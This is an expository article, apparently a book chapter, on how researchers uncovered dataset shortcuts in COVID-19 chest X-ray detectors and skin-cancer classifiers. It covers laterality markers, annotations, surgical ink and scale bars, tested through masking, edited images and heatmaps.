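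The probes' confidence jumped early, at the third block of the network, as it would for noise from a scanner. But the Imaging Dynamics X-rays also have a small, local feature, an R marker in the corner. Because the marker and the scanner always appeared together, Pedersen and colleagues could not tell which was the shortcut. Erasing the R from some images would be one way to find out.

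## How were dataset shortcuts found in COVID-19 detectors?

Dozens of groups built COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays in 2020, and researchers have tested such detectors by editing markers in the X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues did this as their last step, after their networks had done badly on X-rays from other sources. Another group had found dataset shortcuts months earlier by blacking out the lungs, without using heatmaps.

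### Positive X-rays from one source, negative ones from another

In the spring of 2020, few positive X-rays were available for training COVID-19 detectors. Most groups used a GitHub repository of images taken from figures in scientific papers and from elsewhere on the web. When DeGrave and colleagues used it, it held 408 X-rays, of which 312 were positive. For negative X-rays, groups used older public collections such as the NIH's.

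With data like these, the source of an X-ray predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly. The AUC for a single yes-or-no cue is $\frac12+\frac{p-q}{2}$. All the positive X-rays come from GitHub, so $p=1$. The negative ones are 112,120 from the NIH and 96 from GitHub, so $q$ is 96 out of 112,216, or 0.0009. A classifier that used only the source would therefore have an AUC of 0.9996. In the pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, using only the hospital gave 0.857.

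*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes several such detectors. One group took 50 positive X-rays from the GitHub repository and 50 healthy ones from a Kaggle collection, and reported 98% accuracy. The Kaggle X-rays are of children, so a network that could tell a child's chest from an adult's would have scored about as well. Another group avoided this problem by using 250 positive and 250 negative X-rays that it had collected itself, and its detector had an AUC of 0.80.

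Some training methods are designed to make a network ignore where an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that these can't help when the source and the diagnosis coincide, because a network that ignored every difference between the sources would also ignore the disease.

It is hard to say how many published detectors had this flaw. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020), a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues, found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020 and kept 61 after two rounds of screening. It judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use, but it considered methodological flaws and biases of every kind and so does not show how many detectors were trained on separate sources. DeGrave and colleagues cite six papers that combined data in this way, and Maguolo and Nanni wrote that in most papers all the positive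 X-rays came from one dataset.

### Blacking out the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni posted their test in April 2020. They used the GitHub repository, which then held 144 frontal X-rays, and three collections without COVID-19: the NIH's, Stanford's and the children's X-rays from Kaggle. They shrank each image so its shorter side was 360 pixels and painted a black square over the middle. The largest square, 300 pixels wide, hid 69% of a square X-ray and left a 30-pixel frame with little or no lung in it.

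They then trained AlexNet, an older and fairly small convolutional network, to tell which collection an image came from. They kept X-rays uploaded by the same doctor together, in either the training or the test data, so that the network could not simply recognise one doctor's images. With most of the lungs gone, a COVID-19 detector should do no better than chance. These are the AUCs for telling GitHub images from the others:

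| Black square | GitHub or NIH | GitHub or Stanford | GitHub or Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 270 pixels | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| 240 pixels, with contrast evened out and top and bottom cropped | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.974 |

Maguolo and Nanni noticed that the Stanford images had stronger contrast and that image proportions differed between the collections. They tried to remove both differences in the last version of the test, but the AUCs barely fell.

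In a second experiment, also on images with blacked-out centres, they trained the network to separate GitHub images from the other collections, but left one of those collections out of training. They then tested it on the missing collection and on GitHub images they had held back. The AUC was 0.68 when they left out NIH, 0.62 for Stanford and 0.36 for Kaggle. The network labelled nearly everything as COVID-19. The Kaggle score fell below 0.5 because the network had seen only NIH and Stanford images as examples of "not COVID-19", and Kaggle's X-rays of children resembled those even less than the GitHub images did.

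Masking gave the first sign in this audit, and it needed only a black square and a small network. The test has the same limitation as the hospital network that Zech and colleagues trained. It shows that the edges of an X-ray reveal its source, but a detector that sees the whole image might still use the lungs. It also doesn't identify which feature at the edges matters. Maguolo and Nanni recommended that every result based on the GitHub images include such a baseline, so that readers can see how much of the score required the lungs.

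### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

DeGrave and colleagues published their audit as a preprint in October 2020 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. In the preprint, they built two datasets. The first imitated the data other groups had used, with positive X-rays from the GitHub repository and negative ones from the NIH. The second, meant to be fairer, had 1,596 positive X-rays from several hospitals in Spain's Valencia region and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital in the same region (the PadChest collection).

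The network was the 121-layer type used in CheXNet. The team trained it first on everyday photographs and then on the X-rays, with one output for COVID-19 and 14 for the findings in the NIH data. They kept all X-rays of a patient in the same part of the data and repeated the training five times with different random splits. The average AUCs were:

| Training data | Internal test | External test (the other dataset) |
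|---|---|---|
| GitHub and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The preprint describes the first of these drops as a loss of half the model's performance, which makes sense if performance is measured from chance, or 0.5. The network trained on GitHub and NIH images scored 0.492 above chance internally and 0.26 above chance externally, a loss of 47%. By the same measure, the network trained on the Valencia data lost 60%.

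The result surprised DeGrave and colleagues, who had expected the Valencia data to contain fewer shortcuts. Maguolo and Nanni had suggested looking for a negative dataset that resembled the positive one, but coming from the same region was evidently not enough to make the two alike. The negative X-rays were older and differed from the positive ones in projection, the direction in which the beam passes through the patient. The beam entered from the front in 58.1% of the positive X-rays but only 4.7% of the negative ones. By the formula for a single cue, projection alone would give an AUC of 0.77.

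### Other explanations for the drop

A network can do worse on outside data for reasons other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested three of them.

The network might have been so large that it picked up quirks a simpler model would miss, so the researchers trained two simpler models, AlexNet and a logistic regression (a weighted sum passed through the sigmoid) that used features from a network trained only on photographs. Their external AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.70. Training for 15 outputs at once might also have hurt performance, so the researchers trained the large network on COVID-19 alone. Its external AUCs were 0.74 and 0.62, slightly worse than before.

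The third possibility was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Scientific papers tend to print X-rays on which the disease is visible, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have clear lungs. The team relabelled the Valencia data so that an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on the relabelled data had an external AUC of 0.74 instead of 0.70 and an internal AUC of 0.973 instead of 0.995. This narrowed the gap from about 0.30 to 0.23, but the external scores varied by 0.05 to 0.07 between repetitions, so the improvement could be due to chance.

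Having mostly ruled out these explanations, the team concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. Their reasoning was that half of the performance was lost on outside data, and part of the remaining half could come from shortcuts that work in both datasets, such as a patient's sex or the X-ray projection. I'd be wary of dividing up an AUC like this.

A misleading cue can make a network score lower on external data than it would using signs of disease alone, so 0.76 may also be an underestimate. The team's own department, the Allen School (2021), was blunter than the preprint, describing the models in its announcement as relying on shortcuts "rather than learning genuine medical pathology".

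### What the heatmaps pointed to

DeGrave and colleagues decided to pinpoint the shortcuts after seeing performance drop on new data, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. They used expected gradients to produce heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also frequently highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative collections. In the preprint, the heatmap for a negative X-ray highlights both the lungs and the marker. On one positive X-ray, the brightest areas are the bottom corners, and on another, only the diaphragm stands out.

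In the GitHub images, the maps highlighted arrows and other annotations. These are clear shortcuts, because people add arrows to published X-rays to show readers where the disease is, and the other three collections had no such annotations. The maps also highlighted the image edges, the outline of the heart, and the shoulders. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 at the edges or the heart's outline, and the team attributed these highlights to differences in how patients stood and in the X-ray projection.

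The team tested whether the maps showed what influenced the network's output. They took 100 X-rays that the network had classified as negative and replaced the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the matching pixels from an average positive X-ray. This changed the output more than replacing the same number of random pixels. The test is weak, since a map could do better than random selection and still miss the most important cue.

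In the preprint, the team also averaged all the X-rays in each of the four collections, which didn't require a network. Averaging blurs the individual patients and leaves whatever sits in the same place in many images. The averages show differences in the markers and in the brightness of the borders. Someone who made these averages at the start would have found two of the main possible shortcuts before training a detector, although the averages can't show whether a detector uses them.

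### Turning negative X-rays into positive ones

To look for further differences between the collections, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. There were no pairs of X-rays of the same patient, one from each collection, to train on, but the method they used, CycleGAN, doesn't need them.

It has four networks. A generator $G$ turns a negative X-ray $X$ into an imitation of a positive one, and a generator $F$ turns a positive X-ray $Y$ into an imitation of a negative one. Each has an opponent called a discriminator. $D_Y$ takes an image and returns the probability that it is a real positive X-ray and not one of $G$'s imitations. Training adjusts $D_Y$ to raise the following quantity, and $G$ to lower it:

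$$L_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y)=\mathbb{E}_{Y}\big[\log D_Y(Y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\log\big(1-D_Y(G(X))\big)\big]$$

If the discriminator gives real positives a score of 0.9 and imitations a score of 0.1, the quantity is $\log 0.9+\log 0.9=-0.21$. If the imitations become so good that the discriminator gives every image 0.5, the quantity falls to −1.39. $F$ and $D_X$ have a matching loss for negative X-rays.

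With this loss alone, $G$ could ignore the patient and draw any convincing positive X-ray. A further loss penalises that by making the round trip return the original:

$$L_{\text{cyc}}(G,F)=\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\lVert F(G(X))-X\rVert_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{Y}\big[\lVert G(F(Y))-Y\rVert_1\big]$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. If $G$ removed the shape of a patient's ribs, $F$ could not restore it and the loss would be large. So the generators tend to keep the patient's anatomy and change whatever distinguishes the two collections. Comparing an X-ray with its redrawn version then shows those differences. Each training run took about a week on one graphics card.

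The generators made the lungs cloudier when they turned a negative X-ray into a positive one, and clearer when they did the reverse. COVID-19 makes lungs look cloudy on an X-ray, so the images contained real signs of the disease that a network could learn. But the generators also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations and changed the brightness at the image borders.

These changes describe the datasets and not the detectors, because the generators never had access to a detector during training. To connect the two, the team ran the detectors on the redrawn X-rays. Measured against the original labels, the AUC fell from above 0.99 to 0.14 in one dataset and 0.11 in the other. An AUC of 0.11 means that in 89% of pairs, the X-ray that had started as negative now scored higher. (An image altered so that a classifier changes its answer is known as a *counterfactual image*.)

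The team concluded from this that the generators had altered most of the features the detectors used. That seems right, but the generators had changed the lungs, markers and borders together, so the AUC doesn't show which changes reversed the predictions. A detector that used only the lungs might also have reversed its predictions.

### Swapping a marker

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays to test the cues separately. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray on which the heatmaps had highlighted them. In another test, they took two negative X-rays and moved the shoulders and collarbones up to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive X-rays.

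They report the network's output in log odds, $s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the sigmoid turns these back into a probability. For the negative X-ray, $s$ was −13.86 before the swap. Since $e^{13.86}$ is about 1.05 million, the probability of COVID-19 was

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{13.86}}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}050{,}000}$$

With the positive patient's marker in place, $s$ was −0.01 and the probability was 49.8%. The table lists the other results. Its last column shows how many of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect than the edit.

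| Edit | Log odds | Probability of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray, marker from the positive one | −13.86 to −0.01 | 1 in a million to 49.8% | 4 |
| Positive X-ray, marker from the negative one | 10.00 to 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% | 0 |
| Negative X-ray, shoulders moved up | −11.24 to −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 to 0.8% | 4 |
| Second negative X-ray, shoulders moved up | −8.75 to −3.33 | 1 in 6,300 to 3.5% | 6 |

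Swapping the markers multiplied the odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the negative X-ray and divided them by about 280 in the positive one. At a threshold of 50%, however, none of the four edits would have changed a diagnosis. The positive X-ray stayed well above the threshold, so the network must have used plenty of other evidence, whether from the lungs or from other shortcuts. The negative X-ray ended up just below 50%. Fewer than 1% of the training images were positive, so a hospital might well choose a much lower threshold, and then the marker would have caused a false positive.

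The random patches are the control. Any pasted rectangle might disturb a network, so the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the marker's size between the same two X-rays and recorded how the output changed. If $r$ of the $n$ patches have a larger effect than the marker, the p-value is

$$\frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

For the negative X-ray it was 0.005 (5/1001), because four random patches raised the output more than the marker did. Some of these patches may have overlapped the marker.

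In a second control, which is more informative about the heatmaps, the team also swapped markers between two X-rays where the maps had *not* highlighted them. The log odds changed by only 0.01 and 0.09, no more than expected from random patches. So in the two pairs tested, the maps correctly indicated which markers the network was using.

The published edits cover only six X-rays, out of more than 112,000 in the GitHub and NIH dataset alone. The p-values compare the marker with other patches of the same image, so they don't measure whether the effect holds for other patients. The tests show that a marker can greatly change this network's output. Measuring how often this happens, or how much of the internal AUC of 0.992 depends on it, would require swapping markers in the whole test set.

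### Cutting out the lungs and discarding the rest

One remedy for shortcuts outside the lungs is to remove everything but the lungs from the image. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, prepared more than 79,500 X-rays in three ways. The version that kept only the lung region had the lowest scores, with an accuracy of 91.5%, but they considered it the most explainable.

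Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, looked into why. They trained a network to outline the lungs and then trained detectors on 2,678 X-rays from eight sources, either whole or with only the lungs left. They report F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision, the share of positive calls that are correct:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

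The best F1 for COVID-19 was 0.94 on whole X-rays and 0.83 on the lungs alone. The team had expected the lungs alone to score higher, and they write that this result was their main reason for using heatmaps. Masking gave the first sign of a shortcut here too, but a lower score after masking is ambiguous because an imperfect lung outline can also remove diseased tissue.

One team used Grad-CAM and LIME, a method that divides an image into small regions and finds those that raise the probability of the predicted class. They combined the maps of all the test images rather than showing a few examples, which an author can pick to suit the argument. The combined maps for whole X-rays were bright in the upper corners, where hospitals usually print annotations. For some networks, the maps for healthy patients and for other kinds of pneumonia were bright almost entirely outside the lungs. The team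 suspected that the networks were using the printed words "AP Portable", but did not erase the words to check.

Masking everything outside the lungs did not remove the shortcut. Teixeira and colleagues trained a network to identify which dataset an X-ray came from, and its F1 score was 0.93 on whole images and 0.78 on the lungs alone. For one dataset, which supplied most of the healthy patients, the score was still 0.91 after masking. Differences in contrast or sharpness also affect the lungs, so masking cannot remove them.

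Using only the lungs, they also trained on positive X-rays from GitHub and tested on positive X-rays from other repositories, and vice versa. The AUC was 0.9, much higher than the 0.76 and 0.70 in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues. But the same collection supplied negative X-rays for both training and testing, so recognising that collection would still have helped the classifier.

### Ten detectors retrained on British hospital data

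Training the same detectors on data without the source flaw can show how much it had inflated the early results. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) did this with ten published models in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*. They trained the models on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospital centres, which supplied both positive and negative images. They then tested them on held-out X-rays from this collection and on X-rays from a hospital trust in Leeds and a hospital in Granada, Spain.

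| Test data | X-rays | AUCs of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out British X-rays | 824 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Leeds | 11,204 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Granada | 852 | 0.59 to 0.71 |

Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90. When the positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals, the best internal score was 0.75, about what DeGrave and colleagues' networks had achieved on external data.

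The new data also contained shortcuts. The beam entered from the front in 83% of the positive X-rays and 65% of the negative ones, so a classifier using beam direction alone would reach an AUC of 0.59. The best model also produced more false positives on X-rays taken from the front.

Harkness and colleagues made heatmaps for the COVID-19 cases that model correctly identified at Leeds. The maps highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart, whose appearance depends on the projection. The finer, gradient-based maps also highlighted annotations and support devices, such as heart monitor wires and breathing tubes. Like chest tubes, these devices are shortcuts but not artifacts.

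In this audit, the heatmaps were the first sign that the models might be using annotations and devices. The external test at Leeds did not suggest a problem, because the best model did slightly better there than on the held-out X-rays. Scores did fall in Granada, but a difference in labeling could explain part of the drop. The hospital there counted an X-ray as positive only if it was taken within 24 hours of a positive test, whereas the British data allowed six weeks. Harkness and colleagues already knew of the earlier findings and were looking for the same kind of shortcut. They did no edit tests to confirm what the maps suggested.

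They also cropped the X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs and retrained the three best models. The models did marginally worse at Leeds, which they attribute to the loss of annotations outside the chest. The best model's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.77, so either it had relied little on those annotations or the retrained version used other cues inside the rectangle, where the wires and tubes were still visible. The cropped version made more errors on patients with other kinds of pneumonia (51%, compared with 40% before cropping).

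The Granada data provide a different kind of evidence that the best model had learned something about the disease. The X-rays all came from one type of scanner and had the same projection, and radiologists had graded the positive ones by severity. The model missed 99% of the infected patients whose X-rays looked normal, about 94% of the mild cases, 70% of the moderate ones and 33% of the severe ones. A model that relied mainly on the scanner or the projection would not be expected to miss mild cases more often than severe ones. However, severely ill patients also tend to have more tubes and wires, which the model could have used to detect them.

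## How were ink markings and rulers found in skin-cancer classifiers?

DeGrave and colleagues published marker swaps for six X-rays. Skin is easier to experiment on because a doctor can photograph a mole, draw next to it and photograph it again. Winkler and colleagues did this with 130 lesions and tested a commercial classifier on the photographs.

Clinical follow-up of moles made surgical ink an obvious suspect, even without a heatmap. Doctors photograph worrying moles at intervals to see whether they change. Some benign moles had barely changed, yet the classifier labeled them malignant when ink was visible in the photograph.

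### The same moles with and without ink

The classifier was a convolutional network sold in Europe as a medical device. It was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are close-ups that doctors take through a lit magnifier held against the skin.

Winkler and colleagues photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. They marked the skin with gentian violet, a purple dye that surgeons use, and photographed the same lesions again. They then cropped the images by hand to remove the ink. The counts in this table were calculated from the percentages they published.

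| Photographs | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Because each mole serves as its own comparison, these totals also limit how many individual moles changed category. Let $b$ be the number of moles that the network flagged only with ink, and $c$ the number it flagged only without ink. Then

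$$b-c=58-17=41$$

Since at most 17 harmless moles changed from suspected melanoma to benign in the classifier's output when ink was added, between 41 and 58 changed the other way. If ink had no effect, a mole that changed category would be equally likely to change in either direction. Even in the least favourable case, with 58 changes one way and 17 the other, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be a few in a million.

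A second photograph can differ from the first in more than the ink, for example in focus or lighting. The cropped images mostly rule out such differences as the cause of the false alarms, because once the lesion's surroundings were removed, there were only three moles that the network still classified as malignant.

But three false alarms is far fewer than the 17 on unmarked photographs, which had no ink to remove, so cropping must have helped in some other way. Cropping also removes hair, gel bubbles and healthy skin, and it makes the lesion fill more of the network's input. We can't tell from the three sets of photographs which of these changes reduced the false alarms.

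### Why the AUC barely moved

The ink cut specificity by almost half but lowered the AUC only from 0.969 to 0.922, so the AUC alone understates the harm. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the lesions, so ink that raised every score without changing their order would leave it the same, however many moles crossed the threshold.

The AUC on a fully marked set may understate the problem in a clinic, where some photographs have ink and others don't. Suppose a mole scores 0.3 without ink and 0.75 with it, while a melanoma scores 0.7 without ink and 0.9 with it. The melanoma ranks higher when both have ink, but the mole ranks higher when only the mole does.

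Melanomas made up 18% of the lesions in the study, a larger share than most clinics would see. In a group of 1,000 lesions that included 20 melanomas, the measured sensitivity and specificity imply that the network would flag about 19 melanomas and 156 moles without ink, so about one in nine flagged lesions would be a melanoma. With ink on every lesion, it would flag all 20 melanomas and about 531 moles, so only about one in 28 would be a melanoma. The extra melanoma is weak evidence that ink improves detection, because it reflects a single lesion among the study's 23 melanomas.

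### What four heatmaps added

Winkler and colleagues also made heatmaps with the plain gradient method and published them for four moles. The ink appears to drive the network's answer for two of the moles and to have no effect on it for the other two.

These maps are consistent with the photographs but are much weaker evidence. A plain-gradient map doesn't show whether ink that appears bright on it raised or lowered the score, and ink may appear dark only because the score had leveled off. Comparing a mole's scores with and without ink would show whether the network ignored the ink on that mole.

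According to the study's abstract, the heatmaps indicated that the markings "were associated with the increased false-positive rate". That association comes from the counts, because four heatmaps from a set of 107 moles can't establish a rate. The heatmaps do suggest that the effect varied from mole to mole, and the counts confirm this, since the network still classified 49 of the marked moles as benign.

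The paired photographs show how often and in which direction adding ink changed the diagnosis, even without heatmaps. The heatmaps would have been more useful if the cause had been unknown, but the researchers had added the suspected cue themselves.

### Where did the association come from?

Winkler and colleagues suggest the explanation that ink was more common beside melanomas than beside moles in the training images. They also counted markings in the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a large collection from several clinics in which some moles have coloured patches beside them. Ink appeared in 2.4% of the melanoma images and 2.3% of the mole images.

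A classifier that used only the ink in that archive would have an AUC of 0.5005, by the formula for a single yes-or-no cue. The ink is so evenly distributed that a network could learn almost nothing about melanoma from it.

So the origin of the association remains unexplained. The network's other training images may have had more ink on the melanomas. The network may instead have reacted to the ink's colour, since blue areas within a lesion can be a sign of melanoma. In that case, it might not have needed many marked examples. Marking the same moles in another colour would help distinguish these explanations.

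### Scale bars pasted onto the same lesions

Many dermoscopic images include a scale bar, a small ruler that shows the size of the lesion. In a second study, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. They again used 107 moles and 23 melanomas.

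This time the researchers used a computer to add the suspected artifact, scale bars from different manufacturers, to the photographs. This produced six sets with a bar and one without, 910 images in all. The method is more controlled than drawing on skin because every pixel outside the bar stays the same.

On images without a scale bar, the network caught 20 of 23 melanomas (87.0% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 13 of 107 moles (87.9% specificity), with an AUC of 0.953. None of the six scale bars changed sensitivity significantly, and it ranged from 87% to 95.7%. Four of them sharply reduced specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%.

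A specificity of 0% means that the network classified all 107 harmless moles as malignant. The highest sensitivity in the reported range corresponds to 22 of 23 melanomas, so the network must also have missed at least one melanoma with that bar. Even the bar with the smallest effect of the four led to 60 false alarms, about as many as the ink had caused.

Two bars also significantly reduced the AUC, to between 0.520 and 0.848, and 0.520 is close to random scoring. At least two of the four bars that reduced specificity did not significantly reduce the AUC. Those bars probably raised the scores of melanomas as well as moles. Raising the threshold might fix the problem for a clinic that always used one such bar, but not for a clinic that receives photographs from several kinds of device.

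The two bars that did not significantly reduce specificity serve as a partial control, like the random patches in DeGrave and colleagues' test. Pasting a bar onto the image was evidently not enough by itself to reduce specificity significantly. The network's response depended on something about the bar's design, such as its colour, thickness or position, so it would be wrong to conclude that this network treats rulers in general as a sign of cancer.

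The abstract mentions no heatmaps, and the main result doesn't depend on any. Heatmaps might have helped show which part of a scale bar mattered, although an investigator could also test this by erasing the numbers or tick marks one at a time. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping scale bars out of images meant for such networks unless specific measures counteract their effect, and they gave the same advice about markings in the ink study. Their figures apply to the software versions they tested, and retraining could have changed the behaviour since then.

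### The ruler story and its retellings

The best-known ruler story is older and concerns another network, which Stanford researchers trained on about 129,000 images of benign and malignant lesions. They reported in *Nature* in 2017 that it performed as well as dermatologists. One of them, the dermatologist Roberto Novoa, described the network's problem with rulers in an interview with The Daily Beast. The interview is probably from the same year, since it says the *Nature* paper had come out "in February".

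According to Novoa, dermatologists tend to measure only worrying lesions, so images with a ruler were more likely to show cancer. He said the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler, and warned that it could misinterpret a ruler that was there for some other reason.

The scholarly reference for the story is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), by Narla, Kuprel, Novoa and colleagues. This three-page commentary responds to two letters about automated diagnosis. Its abstract discusses opportunities and pitfalls but doesn't mention rulers.

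The interview gives no number for the effect and describes no heatmap or edit test. Without such evidence, the reported observation doesn't show that the network used the ruler. Suppose 60% of lesions with a ruler are malignant and 20% of those without. A perfect classifier that didn't use rulers at all would label 60% of the first group malignant and 20% of the second, so it would still be "more likely" to label a lesion malignant when there was a ruler.

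The Stanford team could have separated the two possibilities by comparing the network's predictions for benign lesions with and without rulers, or by erasing the rulers and running the network again. They may have had such evidence, but the interview doesn't include any, so their story is best read as a plausible observation by people who knew the model and the data.

Retellings have stated the claim more strongly. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) took the story from a list of AI systems that met their stated goals in unintended ways. In its one-sentence version, which is close to Novoa's, the model had determined that lesions photographed with rulers were more likely to be cancerous.

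In a later version, posted on a forum run by the software company Alteryx, SydneyF cites the same list and writes that the network learned about rulers "instead of leveraging the features of the skin lesions". This is a stronger claim than Novoa's statement that rulers influenced the network, which leaves open the possibility that it also used the lesion. Some versions go further still and describe the network as a ruler detector.

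A classifier that detected only rulers would need very unusual data to score well. By the single-cue formula, an AUC of 0.9 requires the share of cancers with a ruler to be 80 percentage points higher than the share of benign lesions with one, for instance 85% and 5%. Neither the interview nor either of the two retellings gives the share of images with rulers in either group.

The scale-bar study is better evidence than the older story that a ruler can change a classifier's answer, because it measured the effect on the same lesions. It found that some bars had a severe effect and others had no significant effect, a variation the older story doesn't report. However, the study came later and tested a different network.

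### Covering the lesion

The tests with ink and scale bars started with artifacts that researchers already suspected. Another approach, which doesn't require guessing in advance what the network uses, is to hide the lesion and see whether the network can still make the diagnosis. If it can, something else in the image must be informative.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, used 2,594 images from the ISIC archive and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They made four versions of each image, differing in what was covered, then trained separate networks on each version and tested them on images covered in the same way.

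| Version | What remained |
|---|---|
| Full image | Everything |
| Lesion blacked out | The lesion's outline and the skin around it |
| Black box over the lesion | The size of the box and the skin outside it |
| Black box of at least 250×250 pixels | A narrow frame of skin |

The largest box hid about 70% of each 299×299-pixel image, leaving a frame some 25 pixels wide if the lesion was in the middle. Performance fell as the team removed more of the image, but it stayed well above chance. Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, in *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, give the AUCs as 0.88 for full images and 0.74 with the largest box. As a check, Bissoto and colleagues trained a network on completely black images, and it scored 0.50, which is chance level.

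They compared these results with an earlier study in which 157 German dermatologists judged 100 uncovered images from the ISIC archive and achieved an AUC of 0.67. A network given images with the lesion hidden had therefore done better than doctors who saw the whole image. The comparison is unfair to the doctors, because the network was tested on different images. The ISIC network had also trained on about 1,800 images from the collection used to test it, so it could have learned that collection's quirks.

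The Atlas grades its lesions by how difficult they are to diagnose. For the difficult ones, covering the lesion made no real difference to the network's score. Bissoto and colleagues took this to mean that the network had never learned the clinical signs in these cases and was probably using artifacts from the start.

The researchers also ran the opposite experiment, giving networks maps of five features that dermatologists look for inside a lesion, such as streaks and globules. Adding these maps to the full images did not improve the score. Networks trained on the maps alone did worse than networks trained on the skin around a blacked-out lesion.

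The pattern also appeared when the team trained on the ISIC images and tested on the Atlas, but scores were lower overall. Testing on another collection can't expose an artifact that both collections share, although it is normally a good way to find artifacts.

### What could the frame have contained?

Bissoto and colleagues list dark corners, ink, gel bubbles, colour charts, ruler marks and hair as artifacts that occur in such images. They did not test which of these the networks had used, leaving that to later work. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reports that Mikołajczyk and colleagues found a strong correlation between lesion type and artifacts such as black frames and ruler marks. It also cites a later paper by Bissoto's group, which concluded that the leading methods for removing bias do not handle these artifacts effectively.

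Some of the surviving information may not have been an artifact. When a lesion was too large for the standard box, the team used a larger one, so the size of the box still identified the biggest lesions, and melanomas are usually bigger than benign lesions. The skin around the box could also show signs of a patient's age or sun damage, which are relevant to melanoma risk. Bissoto and colleagues thought it unlikely that medical information remained, because dermatologists' checklists can't be applied once the lesion is gone, but a network isn't restricted to those checklists.

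As with Maguolo and Nanni's blacked-out chest X-rays, a network trained on full images might also rely on the edges very little.

Nunnari and colleagues looked at this by covering the edges of the images and leaving the lesion visible. They used 7,818 ISIC images, 1,113 of melanomas and 6,705 of moles, and retrained the VGG16 network on each version of the images ten times, with different splits of the data. The average AUCs were as follows.

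| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.948 |
| Outer 30% blacked out | 0.937 |
| Corners blacked out, leaving a circle | 0.938 |
| Everything but the lesion and a thin rim blacked out | 0.930 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 0.955 |

Blacking out the outer 30% of the image lowered the AUC by 0.011. The drop was statistically significant but small for a region that alone was enough for an AUC of 0.74 in the earlier study, though the two studies used different networks and selections of images, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The drop was probably small because a network can learn most of the same information from the lesion. The edges matter most when they suggest a different diagnosis from the lesion, as with a harmless mole surrounded by ink.

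Nunnari and colleagues also point out that the small drop could mean either that the edges contain a misleading cue or that healthy skin helps somewhat with the diagnosis. On two smaller datasets, they found no clear differences in AUC between the versions.

Their results only modestly support cropping as a remedy. Cropping raised the AUC by 0.007 and sensitivity from 76.3% to 79.9%, but the sensitivity gain was not significant. The commercial network had gained much more from cropping, but in that study the researchers cropped only the test images and compared them with photographs showing fresh ink.

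### Heatmaps that light up an empty border

Nunnari and colleagues then made a Grad-CAM heatmap for every test image and used software to sort the maps by whether they were bright along the image border or only towards the centre. The result is a reason for caution when using heatmaps to search for rulers.

| Version | Bright at the border when the answer was "melanoma" | Bright at the border when the answer was "mole" |
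|---|---|---|
| Full image | 6% | 87% |
| Outer 30% blacked out | 0% | 99.97% |
| Cropped to the lesion | 36% | 60% |

(The percentages combine the paper's counts for right and wrong answers.) With full images, most maps for "mole" were bright at the border. When the border was solid black, with no ruler, dark corner or hair in it, an even larger share of the maps were bright there (6,268 of 6,270). A person who saw a few of the full-image maps might well attribute the brightness to one of those features.

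The authors think a network that finds no signs of melanoma in the lesion tends to base the answer "mole" on some other part of the image, even an empty one. A related explanation is that the answer "mole" may depend mainly on the absence of melanoma features, which has no location for a heatmap to highlight. Either way, a bright border on one of these maps is not evidence of an artifact.

Maps for "melanoma" were usually bright in the centre, so a bright border might be worth investigating. Among the full images, the network wrongly flagged 445 moles as melanomas, and 20 of their maps were bright at the border. Those 20 images would be good places to look for ink or a scale bar, since both had caused false alarms in the commercial networks. Nunnari and colleagues do not describe what was in them.

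## Can heatmaps find an artifact that nobody suspected?

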